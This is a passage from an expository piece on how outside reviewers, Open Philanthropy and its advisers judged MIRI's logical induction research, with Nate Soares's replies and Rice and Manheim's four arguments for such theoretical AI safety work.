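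Outside reviewers were less impressed, although they were reading earlier work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own advisers, to assess three MIRI papers. These were the papers on inductive coherence and on learning with delays, and one about a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic. One reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by inductive coherence, and another thought the paper on delays added very little to what was already known. A third was enthusiastic about the general area and considered the researchers smart, but thought they lacked "real computer science sensibilities".

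Soares agreed that neither of the first two papers was compelling alone. He was interested in how they were related, since attempts to combine their methods had led to logical induction. He also defended the unusual choice of problems. He suggested that some deep problems may not be very hard but fit standard methods poorly, and that a small nonprofit could pick this "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". The criterion is probably the best evidence for that view, but the reviewers had not seen it.

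Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. One of its main reasons for the second grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher it regarded highly. On balance, though, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical about the value of MIRI's research.

At the 2016 question session, Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered a mixed list of outside opinions for people who could not judge the mathematics. According to Bensinger, Scott Aaronson thought logical induction was important and theoretically interesting. No leading decision theorist had given MIRI's decision theory a significant public endorsement, and Open Philanthropy's research advisers did not think logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety.

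### Whether it answers the wrong question

One of those advisers explained the doubt in a review of inductive coherence. The definition guarantees that a reasoner will eventually exploit certain patterns, so it measures the reasoner's strength. A system that misses a pattern can still be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. The definition also allows dangerous systems, because a reasoner with limited computing power can be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computing would correct the error.

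The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave double Q-learning as an example of research that helps. Ordinary Q-learning, a popular way to train systems by reward, systematically overestimates how good a system's situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it improved the performance of real systems.

Most of this applies to logical induction too. Its calibration theorems provide some of what the adviser asked for, but only in the long run. The criterion also does not address what an agent wants, which is supposed to be the source of most of the danger.

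Logical induction also fits poorly with MIRI's own agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein wanted to limit to tools for building aligned systems rather than intelligent systems in general. Anyone who wanted a capable reasoner for any purpose would want the seventeen listed properties. Soares and Fallenstein included logical uncertainty because an agent has to reason about the effects of its plans without working out every consequence, and they considered it vital that this reasoning be trustworthy. That is a good reason to want reliable reasoning, but it applies to almost any research that makes AI more competent.

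In reply, Soares accepted that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected the large machine-learning community to do it anyway. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and about whether basic research can change what kind of AI gets built first. He also argued that relying on rough heuristics does not make theory unnecessary, because if the heuristics approximate a method that would fail even with unlimited computing power, the approximation will probably fail too.

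Soares and Fallenstein had illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton could not be a mere machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. More than a century later, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but the ideal solution defines what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. The hope is that logical induction will do the same for reasoning.

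A second adviser doubted that the paradoxes of self-reference would trouble a reasoner that judged its own reliability from evidence, as people do. Soares mostly agreed, and cited the forthcoming logical induction paper as progress toward making that intuition precise. The paper's self-trust theorem makes it precise for one kind of idealized reasoner. This clarifies the problem, but it is also some evidence that the worry was less serious than MIRI had feared.

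How much such gains help depends on what one expects theory to do. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish four arguments for this kind of research, and logical induction does very differently on each:

- The research may simply be of some use, without being the most important work to do. Logical induction easily meets this standard, since people now use it to ask when one reasoner should trust another.
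- It may make researchers less confused, which would help them notice and fix problems. This is the best argument for the criterion. Rohin Shah objects that there are too many steps between an imprecise theory of rationality and a working system.
- It may lead to a theory so exact that somebody could build at least one safe AI from the ground up. Logical induction could supply only a part of this, and an impractically slow one. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, noted that Solomonoff induction is similar in spirit and does not seem to have been applicable to real systems.
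- It may lead to a theory that predicts the behavior of any AI, however people built it. The criterion is no help here, because no finite record of a system's beliefs can show whether the system satisfies it.

Rice and Manheim also record a more basic doubt, which they attribute to Paul Christiano, that the details of good reasoning may be too messy for any short criterion to capture. Wei Dai has worried instead that research of this kind might succeed and speed up AI capabilities more than safety. Logical induction has so far given little reason for that worry, because it is too slow to make any system more capable.

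In his reply, Soares expected that, by default, people would not understand in any principled way how the first very capable systems reason, and this has largely come true. *Math for AI safety* notes that even the engineers who design today's models often can't follow their thinking, except by reading the text that the models write as they reason. But Soares also hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, and logical induction did not do that. The remaining case for its relevance is that its concepts might help people understand systems built in other ways. In the chess analogy, early programs visibly searched a shortened version of Shannon's tree, but nobody has shown that a trained model's beliefs come from anything like a market of traders.
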